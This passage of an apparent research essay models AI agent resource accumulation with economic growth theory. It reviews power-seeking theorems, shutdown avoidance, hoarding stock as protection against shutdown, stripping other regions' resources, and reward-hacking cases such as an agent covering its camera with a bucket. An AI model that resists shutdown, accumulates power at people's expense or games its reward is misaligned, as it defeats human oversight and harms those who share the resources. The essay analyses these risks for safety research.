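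In a case between these two, the reward is cash paid into an account that the agent still controls. The agent will hold only 8.5 units of machinery, because more would not repay its cost. But it also adds 1.62 units of cash to the account each period, so after 100 periods it controls 162 units of cash on top of the machinery. A measure of how much the agent can command should include both.

**Engagement**, such as the minutes people spend with an app, is a flow, but rewarding it can mean valuing either consumption or a stock. If each extra minute uses up the agent's resources, such as computing time or new material, the reward is for consumption. If minutes simply rise with the size of the audience, the audience is a stock that yields reward for as long as the agent keeps it, so the agent has every reason to put all its resources into growth.

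Most services would use a reward that depends on both consumption and stock. Suppose the audience is part of the agent's stock, minutes of attention equal its spending on users times its stock to the power 0.3, and its reward is the logarithm of the minutes. The reward is then ln c + 0.3 ln k, where c is spending and k is stock. The agent settles at 17.2 units of stock, twice what it would hold if the reward depended only on spending.

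## Would continuously rewarded AI agents accumulate less?

The argument that they would has five premises:

1. Earning the reward uses up resources.
2. Extra resources bring diminishing returns.
3. The agent is impatient enough to settle for a modest stock.
4. The agent has no other use for its stock.
5. Training gives the agent the goal that its reward measured.

If all five hold, the modified golden rule applies. In the common example, with a discount rate of 0.03, the agent settles at a stock of 8.5, while an agent rewarded for its final balance heads for 89.4. Some premises matter much more than others:

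| Premise that fails | An example | Stock the agent heads for |
|---|---|---|
| Earning the reward uses up resources | The reward is each step's gain in net worth | 89.4 |
| Returns diminish | Machines can do all the work | No limit |
| The agent is impatient | It does not discount | 17.2 |
| Stock has no other use | Stock lowers the risk of shutdown | 10.9 |
| The goal matches the reward | The agent comes to value stock for itself | Up to 89.4 |

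The timing of the reward also has an effect, but a smaller one. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for what it pays out to its owner. If the agent receives each reward immediately, it discounts later payouts and settles at a stock of 8.5. If the developer instead gives the total payout as one reward at the end, every payout has the same weight, so the agent heads for the golden-rule stock of 17.2.

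The answer also depends on the agent chosen for comparison. A language model rewarded only for passing a final check has no reason to hold more than it needs to pass, so an agent rewarded for every payout may well accumulate more. The argument that continuous reward reduces accumulation therefore applies when the comparison is with an agent that aims for a large final stock, not with one that aims only to finish a task.

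### Rewards that cost nothing to earn

A business that pays dividends gives something up whenever it earns its reward. The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern agents that give up nothing. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, models an agent that moves among a finite set of states and at every step receives a reward that depends only on its current state. The power of a state s is the reward the agent can expect to collect after it, averaged over the goals the agent might have:

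power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the best discounted return from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step.

The paper proves that a state with more options has at least as much power for most goals, at any discount factor γ below 1. It counts goals by shuffling a set of rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter one of three rooms and stay there, and the four destinations have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The best reward is in a room in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases, however impatient it is.

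This agent earns a reward at every step and still tends to avoid shutdown, so continuous reward does not by itself make an agent indifferent to its options. But the agent uses up nothing by staying in a room. In a growth model, the natural states are levels of stock, so attaching a reward to a state rewards the agent for holding that stock. The theorem therefore covers agents for which the first premise fails.

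Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that they offer little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. He also questions whether counting shuffled rewards can predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by the same count most agents would enter it. Either they really would, which gives designers an easy way to retire them, or they would recognise Dreamland as a kind of shutdown and avoid it, in which case the count is a poor guide to behaviour.

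The same criticism applies to reward schedules. A developer who rewards an agent for dividends has chosen one of a vast number of possible rewards, and most shuffled versions of that reward are unrelated to dividends.

### Holding resources and taking them

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that does spend resources. The universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them, and its actions in a region may use up resources or produce new ones. In this model, "the value of a history is the value of its final state".

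An agent that doesn't care about a region will provably take resources from it whenever doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and the proceeds allow a better result elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region a little, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

Their example, the Bit Universe, consists of regions filled with bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose one such region holds four 0s, and another region holds four bits the agent doesn't care about. The agent burns the four bits in the second region and uses the energy to change the 0s in the first to 1s. This takes five steps, since the agent can burn one bit and change one bit per region at each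 step.

An agent that values only the final state can strip the other region at any pace. An agent rewarded at every step for the number of 1s has a reason to finish in five steps. Continuous reward makes it strip the region sooner but no less thoroughly, because each 1 keeps earning reward and requires nothing to maintain.

The theorems also hold under this change, because their proofs add up value across regions and still work if the agent also adds up value across steps, with or without discounting. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the agent as maximising an undiscounted sum over time, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares define its utility by the final state, but the conclusion is the same under either reading.

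The Bit Universe agent empties a region to get energy and ends up holding none, so a small stock is weak evidence that an agent takes little. In the common example, the pure saver holds over ten times as much stock as the agent that settles at 8.5 but produces only about twice as much. If every unit of output draws on outside materials, the pure saver also uses only about twice as much of them per period. People who want the same materials may care more about how much each agent uses than about how much stock it holds.

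### How small is a modest stock?

Much of Thorstad's case against arguments for power-seeking is about how much power agents would pursue. Even if power helps with most goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, most people want to be paid every month, but very few rob banks to get more. A turnpike gives the amount an agent would accumulate, which these arguments leave out.

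A continuously rewarded agent may still accumulate an enormous amount. The 8.5 in the common example is a stock per worker, so an agent that could employ a million workers would build towards 8.5 million units. If machines replaced labour and only natural resources were fixed, the modified-golden-rule stock could be hundreds of thousands of times the starting stock. The agent would hold far less than a pure saver, but that is not very reassuring if both hold more than everyone else combined.

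An agent can also come to own nearly everything in an economy whose total stock is modest. Suppose human households discount at 0.03 and together hold 8.5 units per worker, so the interest rate is 0.03. An AI agent with log utility and a discount rate of 0.01 owns a millionth of that stock. At first, it earns 3% on its holdings each period and consumes 1% of them, so they grow by 2%. If the households cannot borrow against their wages, the agent eventually holds all the savings because it is the most patient owner. By then the interest rate has fallen to 0.01 and the total stock has risen to 13.1 units per worker.

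Consuming along the way does slow the agent's accumulation. At an interest rate of 0.03, its stock takes about 690 periods to grow a millionfold, while a pure saver's takes about 460. If a period is a year, both leave a lot of time to intervene. If the agent discounted at 0.05, above the interest rate, its holdings would shrink by 2% a period. For an agent in a human economy, the third premise therefore has to be strengthened to require that the agent be less patient than the people it trades with.

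Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which makes an agent perfectly patient, but only within an episode. Agents that work for months would have time to act on that patience.

Impatience also changes what kind of resources an agent wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the more powerful of two options can depend on γ. Agents with γ near 0 may collect short-term power, and agents with γ near 1 long-term power. For example, suppose that an agent must choose between two halls:

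- The first hall has three rooms, all of which lead to the same cellar, where the agent stays for ever.
- The second hall has one corridor, which leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either for ever.

If each place's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula for power gives 0.75 − 0.25γ for the first hall and 0.5 + γ/6 for the second. The first hall has more power when γ is below 0.6, because the agent has more to choose from at once. The second has more when γ is above 0.6, because the choice it offers has a lasting effect.

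An impatient agent also leaves some resources alone that a patient one would take. A resource is worth developing only if it returns at least δ + ρ, and a higher ρ rules out more of those with slow returns. This gives only limited protection to the resources people depend on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that we can't count on a powerful agent ignoring Earth because space has more energy, since the agent could use both. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the biomass on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules, or about ten days of sunlight. If harvesting that biomass takes few resources, even a very impatient agent would find it worth taking.

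### Security, rivals and insurance

The growth model assumes that stock is useful only for producing output. Real resources have other uses, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a general reason to expect agents to want resources. He represents an agent's choices as a tree whose branches end in outcomes and allows any utility function over those outcomes. He considers this approach more general than earlier theorems, which mostly assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

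In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Money, energy and computing power may give a stronger advantage by improving the agent's chances of achieving its goals, whatever they are.

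Saving does not fit this definition well, because saving a unit means not consuming it today. Consuming the unit rules out the outcomes in which the agent saved it, and vice versa. Neither position includes the other, so the theorem does not predict which the agent will choose. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve tradeoffs of this kind. He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

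His proof compares two offers to an agent facing ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one takes the first offer, which guarantees it a good outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome takes the second, because 3/12 is greater than 1/9. How much an agent saves also depends on what it wants, and a growth model can calculate the amount only because it specifies the utility function. The calculation can include other uses for stock.

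**Security.** Suppose operators switch off an agent that has no stock with a probability of 5% a period, and each further unit of stock cuts the remaining risk by about a twentieth. Let λ be the risk the agent faces. If its utility is linear and it consumes c a period, its survival is worth c/(ρ + λ). The stock then settles where

f′(k) + (fall in λ from one more unit) × c/(ρ + λ) = δ + ρ + λ

At a discount rate of 0.03, this happens at a stock of about 10.9, where the risk has fallen to 2.9%. The last unit adds 0.068 a period in output and the equivalent of 0.041 in safety. The same agent would hold 8.5 units if it faced no risk, and 4.1 if it faced a 5% risk that it couldn't influence. A more patient agent has a stronger motive to accumulate for safety because it has more to lose from shutdown. At a discount rate of 0.01, the agent would hold about 34 units, twice the golden-rule stock,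 compared with 13.1 if it faced no risk.

However, operators can often decide whether a larger stock protects an agent from shutdown. If they can switch off an agent with a large stock as easily as one with a small stock, the risk of shutdown only makes the agent accumulate less.

Suppose two agents with log utility also value influence over each other, measured by the logarithm of their own stock divided by the other's. Each takes its rival's stock as given, so it accumulates as if it valued its own stock directly. If influence has the same weight as consumption, both settle at 32.8 units instead of 8.5, and neither is ahead. Both would do better if they agreed on smaller stocks, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

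This objection depends on how far one agent's power reduces another's, and Tarsney's definition doesn't assume any reduction. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so by his definition they all have absolute power. He expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

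Uncertain returns can raise or lower saving. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when an agent waits to collect a single reward, volatility σ lowers the reward's effective growth rate by θσ²/2, where θ is the curvature of the agent's utility. With a growth rate of 10%, volatility of 0.2 and θ = 2, the effective rate is 6%, so the agent behaves as if it were more impatient.

The effect is different for an agent that consumes all along. With constant returns that average 10% and have the same volatility, an agent with θ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.03 consumes 4.5% of its stock a period, compared with 6.5% when returns are certain. It saves more because a bad run would hurt it most when it is poor. An agent with log utility saves the same share whether or not returns are certain, and one with θ = 0.8 saves slightly less when they are uncertain. The insurance objection therefore applies only if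 utility is strongly curved, and not to an agent that maximises a plain sum of payouts. An owner could also weaken the insurance motive by promising to replace the agent's losses.

Tarsney's results apply most strongly to agents that might gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He argues that this would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required a large sacrifice. An agent at its turnpike does have fairly good prospects, since in the common example it consumes 94% of what the golden rule would allow. But an agent that could seize a whole economy's resources would be comparing its turnpike with something far outside the model, and consuming at that level would not deter it. Tarsney expects his results to have much less predictive value in a world of many powerful agents, where none has a realistic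 chance of absolute power.

### Goals that differ from the reward

The argument so far assumes that the agent wants what its reward measured, but training only selects for behaviour that earns reward. Thorstad's 2024 paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the reward function developers use in training from whatever the system learns to optimise internally.

An experiment Thorstad recounts shows how a reward for using resources can produce a goal of holding them. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to seek keys as well as open chests, and where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. If an agent rewarded for payouts made the same mistake with money, it would behave like the pure saver, and the growth model would correctly describe what its reward favors but not what it does.

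Agents can also hold too little stock because they use resources too fast. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them as fast as it could and then deforested new environments. A third agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it could see none. Its developers had measured the wrong thing, so the agent earned its reward but defeated the reward's purpose.

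Thorstad thinks such cases are poor evidence about much more capable systems. The agents were simple, and a model trained on text from almost every field has far more to learn from than they had in a chest-and-key game. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do over thousands of steps when no one asks whether a particular purchase is excessive.

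He argues that misalignment would have to be severe to cause a catastrophe, and that it could be severe in two ways. An agent might put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or it might value its other goals so strongly that achievable amounts of them outweigh the loss from disempowerment. The second depends on how the agent adds up utility over time. Suppose an agent with log utility counts disempowering humans as a one-off loss of 100 units of utility. If it discounts at 0.03 per period, it would need to raise its consumption about twentyfold permanently to make up the loss. If it doesn't discount and has a horizon of 10,000 periods, a 1% rise throughout is enough. Diminishing marginal utility makes such trades less attractive, but patience over a long horizon removes much of this protection.

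Thorstad suggests bounding the agent's utility or making it averse to risk. He also notes that designers choose what an agent cares about. In the Bit Universe, they could give a high weight to the region where humans live, and resources would then flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent would still rearrange that region to suit its own measure of value, filling it with 1s whether or not its inhabitants wanted them. A high weight would therefore remove the incentive to strip the region bare, but it would not be enough if the agent's measure of value were wrong.

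Neither side has shown how often a capable agent's goals will differ from its reward, or in which direction. Tarsney takes no position on how hard it is to align AI systems, but observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### An experiment on reward timing

Existing experiments test parts of the argument, but none isolates the timing of reward. The number-guessing game in *GEM* showed that discounting in training affects behaviour, but it has no resources to accumulate. Agents can accumulate resources in the simulated businesses of *Vending-Bench* and *AutoVend*, but both tests score what the agent has at the end, so they don't show what a model would do if it earned its reward from payouts.

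A suitable experiment would train copies of one model in the same simulated business under four schedules. They would vary separately what the reward measures and when it arrives. If the business follows the common example, starts with a stock of 1, runs for 50 periods and cannot turn machines back into cash, the theory predicts these stocks for linear utility and a discount rate of 0.03:

| What the reward measures | When it arrives | Stock in period 25 | Stock in period 50 |
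|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Each period's gain | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Stock | All at the end | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Payouts | Each period | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Payouts | Total at the end | 17.2 | 5.1 |

Comparing the two payout rows would isolate the effect of timing, which comes entirely from discounting and should disappear at γ = 1. Comparing payouts with stock would show the effect of rewarding one rather than the other, which should be larger. The experiment would have to run for more than 5.5 periods, because all four agents save everything until then.

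Frequent rewards are also easier to learn from, so the agents rewarded at the end might perform worse for that reason alone. If the two rows for stock differed, the gap would measure that problem, because the theory predicts no gap.

Three additions would test the other premises. To find out what the agents had learned to want, the experimenters could move them to a business where machines are plentiful and new ones add nothing to payouts. An agent that kept buying machines would be making the same mistake as the one that collected keys. To test the security motive, they could add a 5% risk of shutdown, which one group could reduce by holding more stock and another could not affect. In theory, over a long horizon, the first group would settle near 10.9 units and the second near 4.1. They could also have every agent draw materials from a shared pool and record how much each takes, since an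 agent that pays out everything it earns may hold little and still empty the pool.
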